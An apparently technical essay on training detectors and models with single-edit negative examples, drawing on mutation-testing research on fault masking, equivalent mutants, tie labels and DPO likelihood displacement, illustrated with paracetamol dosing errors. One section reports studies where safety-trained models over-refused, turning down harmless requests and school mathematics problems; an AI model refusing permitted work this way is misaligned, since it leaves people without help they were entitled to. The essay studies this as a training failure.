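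That inference depends on the assumption that each step receives two values and passes on two. If the first step could also pass on the original x and y, it could select the first result and the second step could select the other, so each fault would be in its own step. Whether faults are separable therefore depends partly on how someone divides up a program, and would be at least as hard to determine for a language model's answer.

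The distinction matters because a guarantee holds for separable faults. Let i be the set of inputs for which the faulty g passes on a wrong value, and j the set for which the faulty h gives a wrong output even though g is correct. Take an input k in neither set.

1. Because k is not in i, the faulty g passes on the correct value, so gₐ(k) = g(k).
2. The faulty h therefore receives exactly what it would have received from a correct g.
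3. Because k is not in j, the faulty h turns that value into the correct output, so h_b(gₐ(k)) = h(g(k)).

The combination can therefore fail only on inputs in i or j, which one of the faults already affected on its own. But that effect may be a wrong total that doesn't change the verdict, as in the dosage program, so the two faults could still cause harm together despite the guarantee.

Even this guarantee no longer holds when faults interact strongly. The proof depends on tracing a correct value from one part to the next, which is impossible when the faults are inseparable because they leave no such value. According to Gopinath and colleagues, any function could then replace the original, so any input might fail.

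The same two slips in a comparison illustrate this better, unlike the swap example, where all three faulty versions fail on the same inputs, those where x and y differ. Suppose a program approves a day's paracetamol if the total is below a limit of 5 g.

| Code | Total of 4 g | Total of 6 g |
|---|---|---|
| `total < limit` | approves | rejects |
| `limit < limit` | rejects | rejects |
| `total < total` | rejects | rejects |
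| `limit < total` | rejects | approves |

Each slip alone makes the program too cautious. It rejects everything, because nothing is smaller than itself. Both slips together make it approve overdoses. If the first step can pass on only two values, these faults are inseparable too. A test with 4 g kills all three mutants, so the coupling effect holds here, which would satisfy a tester. But someone who had seen only the single slips would have no reason to expect a program that approves 6 g.

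Gopinath and colleagues also exclude recursion from the guarantee. In recursion, a function receives its own output as input, so a faulty function can interact with its own earlier mistakes, and the failing inputs may spread beyond i and j. A language model is similar because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The guarantee would therefore be hard to rely on for model outputs even if the errors were separable.

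### Combinations that are harder to detect than their parts

Jia and Harman introduced the term "subsuming" for higher-order mutants that are harder to kill than the single mutants they combine, and looked for them in ten programs. A higher-order mutant is strongly subsuming if some test kills it and every test that kills it also kills each of its single mutants. In symbols, T_h ≠ ∅ and T_h ⊆ T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ, where T_h is the set of tests that kill the higher-order mutant and T₁ to Tₙ are the sets that kill each single mutant.

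*Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with three tests. Two of the tests kill each single mutant, but only one test kills the combination. If a tester removed that test to save time, the other two would still kill both single mutants, but the combination would survive.

In the same example, Tarantula, a tool that locates faults by comparing which lines run in failing and passing tests, correctly highlighted the changed line in each single mutant. When the mutations were combined, it highlighted an unchanged line and missed both faulty lines. A method that learns to locate single errors in a model's reasoning could fail similarly when there are two.

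Wong and colleagues searched for every strongly subsuming combination in a program by putting all the single mutants into one copy, each with an on/off switch. They ran the tests with a technique that follows all the switch settings at once and records, for each test, a logical formula for the settings that make it fail. A solver then listed the combinations that met the definition. They left out the mutants and tests that were too demanding for this method. They also counted the combinations that are strictly harder to kill, where at least one test catches each mutant separately but misses the combination.

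| Program | Lines of code | Single mutants | Strongly subsuming | Strictly harder to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 19 | 128 | 965 | 6 |
| Cli | 1,585 | 249 | 376 | 21 |
| Monopoly | 4,173 | 366 | 818 | 43 |
| Chess | 4,754 | 956 | at least 16,403 | 216 |
| Validator | 7,563 | 1,941 | 13.4 billion | 281 |

The figure of 13.4 billion is less alarming than it looks, because a combination counts as strongly subsuming even if exactly the same tests kill it and each of its parts. A few dozen mutants that all fail the same tests can combine in billions of ways. Those combinations don't threaten the coupling effect, since any test that catches one part also catches the whole. The last column is closer to what a safety trainer should worry about, and its numbers are small.

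In *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?*, Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues tried every usable pair of mutants in nine Java programs and found 44,920 strongly subsuming pairs. That is roughly 0.16 percent of the 28 million or so pairs their single mutants could form. The share was about 4 percent in Triangle and 0.06 percent in the chess program. In the Apache study, 2 of the 1,126 random pairs of real changes were strongly subsuming, or 0.18 percent. The two overall shares may be close by coincidence, since the Apache figure rests on only two cases.

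Researchers had generally assumed that these pairs are hard to kill because their faults partly mask each other. Diniz and colleagues tested this by recording which faults each test ran. In 53.5 percent of the pairs, every test that killed the pair ran both faults. In 43.5 percent, each of those tests ran only one of the two, so their effects could not have cancelled. In the rest, some of the tests ran both faults and others ran only one.

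One of their examples is the Triangle program, which classifies a triangle from the lengths of its sides. The program keeps a counter of equal sides, and one fault subtracts from the counter instead of adding to it. Another fault is in a line that the program evaluates only if the counter equals one. For sides of 2, 2 and 3, the counter is wrong, so the program skips the second fault and reports an invalid triangle. Diniz and colleagues don't count this as masking, since the second fault never runs. Al-Bataineh's definition would count it, because it includes faults that prevent others from becoming active. For a detector the practical result is the same, since only the first fault has an effect it can observe.

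### Faults close together and far apart

In the programs that Wong and colleagues searched completely, most strongly subsuming combinations had all their faults in the same class (a unit of related code), and often in the same method (a smaller unit within a class). This pattern was stronger for the combinations that were strictly harder to kill. Wong and colleagues think neighbouring faults are more likely to affect the same data or the same path through the program. More than 90 percent of the combinations contained at most four faults.

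They then used some of these patterns to search larger programs, trying small combinations first and favouring mutants that the same tests kill. One of the programs, Math, is apparently another version of the commons-math library from the Apache study. The new search found 390,533 strongly subsuming combinations there, of which 2,830 were strictly harder to kill. Two older search methods found none.

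This helps explain why the Apache study found almost no masking. Math has 103,663 single mutants, which form about 5.4 billion pairs. A sample of 100 random pairs would almost certainly miss such rare combinations, even though a directed search finds thousands. The Apache study combined real changes, not mutants, but its random pairing had the same weakness.

Other studies have found that faults interact often enough to interfere with debugging. In 2011, DiGiuseppe and Jones examined more than 65,000 multi-fault versions of six programs and found that the most common interaction was one fault obscuring the effects of another. Debroy and Wong (a different Wong) reported a similar result in 2009 for the Siemens suite, a set of small programs with seeded faults. Adding a second fault made a failing test pass more often than it made a passing test fail, though not under all conditions.

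Faults in such small programs can't be far apart, so they should interact more than random pairs from a large library. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because tests for single faults also caught nearly all the pairs in Offutt's very short programs.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what the studies count. Suppose a fault makes 20 tests fail, and a second fault hides it on five of them. Someone studying interference would record five cases of masking, while someone studying the coupling effect would record a detected pair, because 15 tests still fail. Both results would be correct. A ranking of interactions also doesn't show how many pairs interact, so masking can be the most common interaction and still be rare.

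For a chatbot, the count of individual tests is probably more relevant, since a detector may check each answer only once.

Joint harm is less well documented than masking. In the Apache study, an average of 0.04 tests per pair failed only when both faults were present. In commons-dbcp, a library for managing database connections, the average was 0.32, compared with 10.6 tests that caught the faults separately. New failures were more common than hidden ones in that project, but less common in commons-io, a library for reading and writing files. These figures don't cover pairs like Edits A and B, because the study excluded changes that made no test fail.

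Even the Apache study, which used real faults, combined them artificially. Better data would need programs in which several real faults occurred together. Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java faults, can't provide them in its usual form because its creators isolated the faults so that researchers could study one at a time. *Searching for Multi-Fault Programs in Defects4J* (2021) set out to extend the collection for this reason.

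### What single-edit training could cover

Errors that accumulate independently are the easiest for single-error training to cover. A detector that recognizes both errors has two chances to reject the answer, and a model that has learned to avoid each error won't make them together.

Single-edit training could also cover masking, since at least one of the errors causes a failure on its own and can serve as a negative example, but this depends on what the trainer checks. In the liquid medicine example, a detector trained to compare the dose with the prescription would reject the answer with both errors. If the labels were based only on the final volume, that answer would count as correct, and training might reward it.

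With cascades, the training could work by preventing the first error. A model that never misstates the tablet's strength won't be led by that mistake to recommend four tablets. But a pair of finished answers gives the model little practice in catching and correcting its own mistake partway through an answer. The approach also requires a first error bad enough to label. If a small, acceptable imprecision leads to a dangerous recommendation later, the trainer has no grounds for using the imprecision alone as a negative example.

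Single-error examples can cover joint harm even though neither Edit A nor Edit B alone makes the original answer bad, because an edit counts as single only in relation to the answer the trainer starts from. If the trainer starts from the answer with Edit A, which is acceptable, adding the cold remedy is one change and produces the 6 g answer. The trainer can also reach the 6 g answer in one change by starting from the answer with Edit B and raising the doses to 1 g.

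Together, these two pairs would be informative. A model that had learned only to avoid cold remedies could not rank the second pair, because both answers include one, and a model that had learned only to avoid 1 g doses could not rank the first. A model could still rank both pairs correctly by slightly penalizing both features, which would put the 6 g answer last without adding up the doses, but it would also mark down acceptable answers. A trainer who always starts from the 2 g answer and makes one change will never produce either pair.

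## Edited outputs that are no worse than the original

Single-edit training assumes that the edited copy is worse than the original, which is false for edits like Edit A. Mutation testers have the same problem with equivalent mutants and have measured how often it arises.

### Equivalent mutants and weak tests

A mutant M is equivalent to a program P if M(x) = P(x) for every input x. If P runs forever on some input, M must also run forever on that input. The function below is a version of the dosage program, with amounts in grams.

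```python
def check(dose, times, other):
    total = dose * times
    if other > 0:
        total = total + other
    if total > 4:
        return "over"
    return "within"
```

Suppose a mutation operator replaces `>` with `>=`. In the line `if other > 0`, this changes the condition's result only when the person takes no other product, and the mutant then adds zero to the total. No input can reveal the change, so the mutant is equivalent. In the line `if total > 4`, the same replacement produces the earlier mutant that rejects exactly 4 g, which a test can kill. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer, 2016) gives a similar example, in which one change alters the result of one procedure but not of another.

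No algorithm can decide equivalence for every mutant. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then returns 0, and a mutant of it that returns 1 instead. If Q stops, the two return different results. If Q runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Individual cases, like the one above, can still be easy.

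An equivalent mutant survives every test suite, but other mutants survive because the tests are weak. According to *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2012), the tests may never run the changed line, may use the wrong inputs, or may not check the results closely enough. In XStream, a Java library that converts objects to XML, one mutant replaced an "or" with an "and" and produced spurious entries. An existing test triggered this fault but didn't check the output thoroughly, and changing that test was enough to kill the mutant. Another mutant in the same library looked just as suspicious, but it was equivalent because an earlier condition ensured that the altered expression was always true.

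Researchers sometimes skip this distinction to save work. *Cerebro* (2021) treated every mutant that survived both the developers' tests and automatically generated ones as equivalent to the original program. A trainer who assumed that every edit a rater missed was harmless would be taking the same shortcut, with worse consequences.

### How often mutants are equivalent

Schuler and Zeller drew 20 surviving mutants at random from each of seven Java programs and checked by hand whether each was equivalent to the original program. To call a mutant non-equivalent, they had to write a test that killed it. Each mutant took about 15 minutes on average, and the hardest took 130. Of the 140 mutants, 63 (45 percent) were equivalent, and the share ranged from 25 to 70 percent across the programs.

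| Mutation operator | Surviving mutants judged | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a numerical constant | 78 | 44 (56%) |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Leave out a method call | 43 | 13 (30%) |
| Negate a condition | 12 | 2 (17%) |

The operators that change data produced equivalent mutants about twice as often as those that change the program's route through the code, although two of the four groups are very small. Operators can also be designed to avoid the problem. One of the operators tested in *C++11/14 Mutation Operators Based on Common Fault Patterns* (2020) produced no equivalent mutants, but it produced few mutants of any kind.

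The 45 percent applies only to mutants that survived the tests. Schuler and Zeller put the equivalent share of all mutants at 7.39 percent, although their detection rates imply something nearer 9 or 10. A better test suite kills more of the non-equivalent mutants but cannot kill equivalent ones, so the equivalent share of the survivors rises, reaching 100 percent with a perfect suite.

Other estimates vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4 to 39 percent of all mutants. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) gives 17 to 22 percent for comparable studies of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.

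### Detecting equivalent mutants with language models

Shu and colleagues tested language models on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants already known to be equivalent or non-equivalent. They used about half of each set for training and the rest for testing. Their main measure, the F1-score, combines precision (the share of a detector's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). They averaged it over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. The last two rows of the table are comparison figures calculated from the make-up of their test sets.

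| Detector | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned for the task | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned for the task | 85.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| Always answers "not equivalent" | 45.9% | 14.3% |
| Always answers "equivalent" | 13.1% | 45.4% |

On C, prompted GPT-4 did worse than a detector that always answered "equivalent". That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so its result is a poor guide to current models. The fine-tuned models' scores may be inflated, because the mutants came from only 37 programs and a random split would put mutants of the same program in both the training and the test data.

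Shu and colleagues also examined 129 wrong verdicts by hand. In 32 of them, the model overlooked something that an earlier statement in the same method guaranteed. Someone judging an edited answer could make a similar mistake by looking only at the changed sentence.

In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B write privacy faults into code from apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. The model produced 31,677 edited versions, or mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed all existing tests. Of those 9,095, 25 percent were identical to the original code. The researchers contrast this with 10 to 15 percent equivalent mutants for rule-based tools, but the comparison is uneven because the 25 percent covers only mutants that compiled and passed the tests. Identical copies made up about 7 percent of all the mutants the model wrote.

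Foster and colleagues also judged 381 mutants by hand and found 93 in which the model had changed only a comment. In one of these, the model wrote that the code would now skip a check but left the code unchanged. They then used a second prompt to have the same model identify equivalent mutants, which it did with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. Using a simple program to strip out the added comments and discard identical copies first raised the precision and recall of the whole process to 0.95 and 0.96. They attribute this to most of the mutants being easy to judge, not to any special skill of the detector. A trainer who asks a model to spoil good answers should probably run the same simple checks before using the results as negatives.

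### Harmless edits to an answer

Changing "500 mg" to "0.5 g" in the original paracetamol answer is close to an equivalent mutation, since the advice stays the same. Edit A changes the advice by doubling each dose, but the result is still acceptable. The relevant category for preference training is therefore broader than equivalence and includes any edit that leaves the answer no worse by the standard the trainer means to teach.

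Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the prompt. Edit A is acceptable for an adult who takes nothing else, but if the user has mentioned taking 2 g of paracetamol a day in a cold remedy, the same edit raises the daily total to 6 g. The same answer can therefore need different labels for different prompts.

The trainer must also decide whether errors in the working count when the final answer is right. Foster and colleagues counted a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed a value inside the code under test, even if later code would always hide the change from the user. By that standard, the liquid medicine answer with two cancelling errors is worse than the correct one.

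Wrong labels are particularly harmful in single-edit training because they all point the same way. Let d be a detector's score for the original minus its score for a harmless edit, and let q be the share of such pairs in which the label favours the original. The average loss is

−q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d)

and it is lowest when σ(d) = q. If raters labelled these pairs at random, q would be one half and the best gap would be zero, so their mistakes would cancel out. If they favoured the original in 90 percent of pairs, the best gap would be ln 9, or about 2.2. A trainer who always labels the edited copy as worse makes q equal to 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The detector then learns to penalize a harmless feature as heavily as training allows.

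### Over-refusal as indirect evidence

Models can learn false rules of this kind even when every label is correct. Over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests after safety training, is a well-documented example. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful content from requests in a safety training set. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely.

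Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused 3.6 percent of these harmless remainders. After training only on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused all of them. When the training also included general harmless requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71 percent. The rate fell to 45 percent for paraphrases that kept little of the original wording, which suggests that the model was partly reacting to harmless details from the harmful requests.

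Xue and colleagues then replaced the roughly 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones built from the remainders.

| Result | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (OrBench-H) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (Sorry-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

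The matched examples removed nearly all the refusals of mathematics problems and many of the others, but also reduced safety to some extent. These results come from searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude way to identify refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers a related explanation for over-refusal, which is that training on a toxic prompt also changes the model's response to similar prompts, including harmless ones. In its experiments, the models refused more than 20 percent of prompts that only seemed toxic.

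The correct labels in these studies applied to whole requests, not to single edits in answers. A mislabelled edit should be at least as misleading, because the harmless feature is the only difference in the pair that the label can describe. The success of the matched examples also suggests a remedy: showing the model the same feature in a case where it is acceptable.

### Labelling harmless differences as ties

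A trainer can also keep a harmless edit and label the pair as a tie. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use ties to train reward models with a method called Crome. A language model identifies the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse. These pairs get ordinary preference labels. Other pairs get tie labels, to teach the reward model to ignore differences in things like length and layout. The loss for a tie is

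−½ [ ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d) ]

where d is the difference between the two scores. This is the earlier formula with q set to one half. The loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is about 0.69, and it rises to about 1.13 if the scores differ by 2 in either direction.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of answers, Crome raised accuracy on safety questions from 77.5 to 87.1 percent for one version of Gemma-2-9B. That gain reflects the edited pairs as well as the ties. Every version with ties had a higher average score than the one Srivastava and colleagues trained without them, both on RewardBench and on a test that rewrites the inputs without changing their meaning. When they used the reward model to choose among several responses, fewer attacks succeeded than with ordinary reward models, and refusals of harmless prompts were about as common.

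Tie labels can be wrong too. Paraphrasing an answer is the obvious way to make a tie, but it may change the content by accident, and the reward model then learns to ignore a real error. Srivastava and colleagues got their best average RewardBench result by pairing two existing answers with an unrelated question, so that neither was relevant. This works for most qualities, but it looks risky when one answer contains dangerous advice. An answer that recommends 2 g doses of paracetamol is harmful even if the user asked about train times, and a tie label would teach the reward model to rate it the same as a harmless irrelevant answer.

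### Why filtering removes the ingredients of joint harm

Edits A and B are each harmless when judged by the daily maximum, but together they produce the 6 g answer. A trainer who discards harmless edits, as mutation testers exclude equivalent mutants from the score, would therefore discard both of them.

Even perfect detection of equivalent mutants would not prevent this. Suppose a program checks the 4 g limit twice in a row, as a precaution. Deleting either check alone does not change the program's output, so both mutants are strictly equivalent, but deleting both makes the program approve any dose. The same could happen to an answer that gives an important warning twice.

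Parsai and colleagues describe a category of higher-order mutants that tests kill even though every first-order mutant they contain survived. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) formally defines the corresponding kind of harm for image generators. If F(x) is 1 for safe content and 0 for unsafe content, the harm occurs when F(vᵢ) = 1 for every concept vᵢ but F(G(V)) = 0 for the image G(V) that combines them.

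A simple scoring rule shows how the trainer's options differ. Suppose a detector gives an answer the score

s = s₀ + aA + bB + cAB

where A is 1 if the answer recommends 1 g doses and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if it adds the cold remedy and 0 otherwise. The numbers a and b are the effects of each feature alone, and c is the additional effect of having both.

| Treatment of Edits A and B | What the detector learns | Result for the 6 g answer |
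|---|---|---|
| Discard both | Nothing about a, b or c | Unpredictable |
| Label both as worse than the original | a and b are negative | Probably a low score, but acceptable answers also lose points |
| Label both as ties with the original | a and b are zero | Same score as the original, unless c is negative for some other reason |
| Label both as ties, and the 6 g answer as worse than either | a and b are zero, c is negative | A low score, with no penalty for acceptable answers |

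Labelling the edits as ties may be more dangerous than discarding them. A detector that adds up the effects of separate features has no c, so it would score the 6 g answer as highly as the original. The last option rules out such a detector, because the 6 g answer differs from the answer with Edit A by b + c, which must be negative. The tie label sets b to zero, so c must be negative. The ties also rule out the shortcut described earlier, in which a detector slightly penalizes both features.

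### Labelling edits only in combination

One reply to the dilemma, shown in the last row of the table, is to keep the harmless edits but label them as bad only when they occur together. The best evidence that a model can learn from such labels comes from images. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 1,434 sets of individually harmless images that are harmful as a group. One set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. They added an equal number of safe sets and trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, on 80 percent of the total.

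On the remaining sets, the trained model detected 92 percent of the harmful ones, up from 45 percent before training, but the share of safe sets it correctly passed fell from 96 to 90 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no special training for the task, detected 94 percent of the harmful sets but passed only 67 percent of the safe ones. The training examples were labelled combinations with short explanations of how the images were connected. The result supports training on combinations, but it is not evidence that training on single errors would have had the same effect.

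Safe examples are most useful when they share parts with the harmful ones. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced a dataset in which many memes are hateful only because of how the picture and caption combine. For these memes, annotators looked for a minimal replacement picture or caption that made the meme harmless. A detector that uses only the caption can't distinguish between two memes with the same caption, and a detector that uses only the picture has the same problem when the pictures match. In the evaluation sets that *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes, 40 percent of the memes were hateful only because of the combination of picture and caption, and another 40 percent were harmless memes made by these replacements.

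The procedure also identified parts that were harmful on their own. If no new caption could make a meme harmless, the picture itself was hateful. A trainer could apply the same test to an edit by looking for an acceptable answer that contains it. An acceptable answer could contain the 1 g doses of Edit A but not the 2 g doses of Edit C.

The main obstacle is that edits, like mutants, form too many combinations to check. A hundred harmless edits to one answer can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Judging the pairs alone would take more than 1,200 hours if each took the 15 minutes that Schuler and Zeller needed per mutant. Most of that effort would probably be wasted, since pairs of supposedly equivalent mutants rarely changed a test result in the early Cobol experiments.

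Lv and colleagues avoided this search by working backwards. They had language models describe harmful scenarios and split each one into details that looked innocent separately, then generated an image for each detail. A trainer could similarly start from a 6 g answer and look for acceptable answers one change away from it. This takes much less work than testing every pair, but it covers only combinations that a person or model already recognizes as harmful.

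## What a model learns from two nearly identical outputs

Training on a negative example changes the model, sometimes in ways the trainer didn't intend, whereas running a mutant leaves the test suite unchanged. An extreme case comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate whatever text it sees. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on insecure code with labels such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7 percent of tests, compared with 83.3 percent after training on insecure code without labels and 16.7 percent before any fine-tuning. Every output of the model trained on labelled code also included a warning label.

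Preference training doesn't have this problem, because the loss lowers the probability of the worse output. But it lowers the probability of the whole output, including the correct parts.

### The loss when one token differs

Suppose the good answer reads "Take 500 mg four times a day. Do not take other medicines that contain paracetamol." The trainer changes only the dose, to 2 g. For simplicity, treat each dose as one token. Let a be the shared beginning, c the correct dose, e the wrong dose and b the shared ending. The gap between the two log probabilities is then

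[ ln π(c|x,a) − ln π(e|x,a) ] + [ ln π(b|x,a,c) − ln π(b|x,a,e) ]

The shared beginning cancels again. The left bracket grows when the probability of 500 mg rises relative to that of 2 g, as the trainer intended. The right bracket contains the same warning twice, once after each dose. It grows when the warning becomes more likely after 500 mg or less likely after 2 g.

Someone who has just read a 2 g dose needs that warning most. If the model gets the dose wrong and leaves out the warning, the user may add a cold remedy to an overdose. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two ways of reducing the loss. In each, one probability falls to a tenth of its value and the other terms in the formula stay the same.

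| | Model writes 2 g | Warning follows 2 g | 2 g and no warning | Loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 80% | 1% | 0.69 |
| Only the dose changes | 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| Only the ending changes | 5% | 8% | 4.6% | 0.10 |

The loss is the same in both cases, but the compound failure becomes ten times rarer in one and more than four times as common in the other. The loss also doesn't determine what replaces the warning. It could be a correction of the dose, which would be an improvement, or another error.

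This follows from the formula, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on single-edit pairs. There are two reasons to expect the dose to change more than the ending, at least at first. Raising a token's score increases its log probability at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That rate is 0.95 for the wrong dose and 0.2 for the warning, if we treat each as one token. The model also represents the two contexts similarly, so raising the warning's probability in one and lowering it in the other will partly cancel. But a real ending may contain hundreds of tokens, and small changes to their probabilities can add up.

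*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that DPO changes a model's predictions most for the early tokens of a response and much less for later ones. That might limit the effect on endings, but the finding concerns ordinary pairs, which usually differ from the start. In a single-edit pair, the early tokens are the same in both responses, so they cancel.

### Changing how much the shared words count

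Some trainers have noticed damage to the text that both outputs share and tried to prevent it. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained models for therapy conversations with autistic children, in which the model should not go along with a child's mistake. To make each pair, a language model minimally rewrote a reply to add or remove the fault of going along with the mistake. The replies were about 13 to 17 characters long, so even a minimal rewrite changed much of the text.

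Ordinary DPO raised the share of acceptable replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 58.2 to 86.8 percent. It also shifted the probabilities of shared tokens and of the marker that ends a reply, and both shifts correlated with signs of deterioration such as repetition. Lai and colleagues then weighted changed tokens in the worse reply above 1 and shared tokens below 1, and the share of acceptable replies rose to 92.3 percent. When they ignored the shared tokens in the worse reply completely, the share fell to 87.9 percent, or eight fewer acceptable replies out of 182.

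If shared tokens have full weight in the better reply but only weight w in the worse one, the shared beginning no longer cancels. The term (1 − w) ln π(a|x) remains in the gap, so training also makes that beginning more probable, most strongly when w is zero. Some of the benefit and some of the harm could therefore come from imitating the better reply, not from protecting the ending.

Code has the same problem, since a program and its corrected version are mostly identical. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) leaves the correct tokens of the faulty program out of the loss. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that once a model has written the wrong opening token of a passage, the later tokens often follow sensibly from it, so penalizing them just as heavily may be a mistake.

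In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn text into structured records. The worse output in each training pair was a correct record with a small error, such as one wrong label or a missing entry. They argue that much of DPO's training signal is wasted on punctuation and field names, and that correct tokens can become less probable even as the gap between the two outputs widens. In labelling clinical communication, DPO lowered the score for the main labels in four of six models, with an average change of −0.6 points. Adding a term that raises the probability of correct tokens whenever it drops below a threshold improved the score in all six, by 4.5 points on average.

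### Likelihood displacement

The gap can also widen while the preferred output becomes less probable. Several groups had noticed this before Razin and colleagues named it likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes.

In their simplest experiment, a model reads a statement and replies with one word to show whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

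| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it went to words with a different meaning, and in the "No" over "Never" rows, some went to the opposite answer.

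A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token also has its own list of numbers, called its vector. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. To widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector.

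In an invented example with two-number vectors, the hidden embedding starts at (1, 3). The vector for "No" is (2, 1) and the vector for "Never" is (3, 0), so "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). One training step adds this difference to the hidden embedding, moving it to (0, 4).

| Token | Vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
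| "Never" | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 1.6% | 49.5% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 2 to 4, so the loss has fallen as intended. But the vectors for both words share a large component that expresses disagreement, and subtracting one from the other removed it. The remainder favoured "Yes". Training on a pair of similar doses could fail in the same way, by moving probability to a third dose that appears in neither answer.

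The DPO loss does little to keep the better output's probability from falling. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO can reach its minimum just by making the worse output impossible. Suppose the better output starts at a probability of 0.4 and the worse one at 0.1. If they fall to 0.2 and 0.001, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02 with β at 1, while the combined probability of all other outputs rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

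Their remedy replaces the worse output's probability in the loss with λ times its current value plus (1 − λ) times its value in the reference model. Once the worse output is rare, making it even rarer barely lowers the loss. For a single pair, if every training step lowers the loss, the better output keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability. With λ at 0.5, the better output's probability could not fall below 0.2 in this example.

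Displacement also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalizing wrong answers to mathematics problems could lower the probability of correct ones, or barely raise it. Reducing the penalty on the tokens that contributed most to this problem made it less severe. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a theoretical analysis of models that use search tools, concludes that the harm is greater when the wrong response resembles the right one, or when the model assigns the wrong response a low probability. A single-edit negative resembles the right answer by design, and the model may well assign it a low probability too, since the trainer rather than the model chose the error.

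This form of displacement can't occur in a reward model, because its scores don't have to add up to 1. If the scores of both outputs fall by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

### Measuring similarity from the model's side

For outputs of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let S⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings as it reads through the preferred output, one for each token it has to predict, and S⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred output. Then

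CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and ‖S⁺‖² is the inner product of S⁺ with itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and each group with a higher score had more displacement. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

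Two identical outputs have a CHES of 0. If S⁺ and S⁻ have the same magnitude, 0 is also the highest possible score, so a single-edit pair will usually score near the top for outputs of its length. In theory, the push that raises the preferred output's probability and the push that lowers it then nearly cancel, and a small imbalance could determine whether that output becomes more or less likely. The finding about edit distance is somewhat reassuring, but it came from pairs of whole responses, few of which can have differed by only one token.

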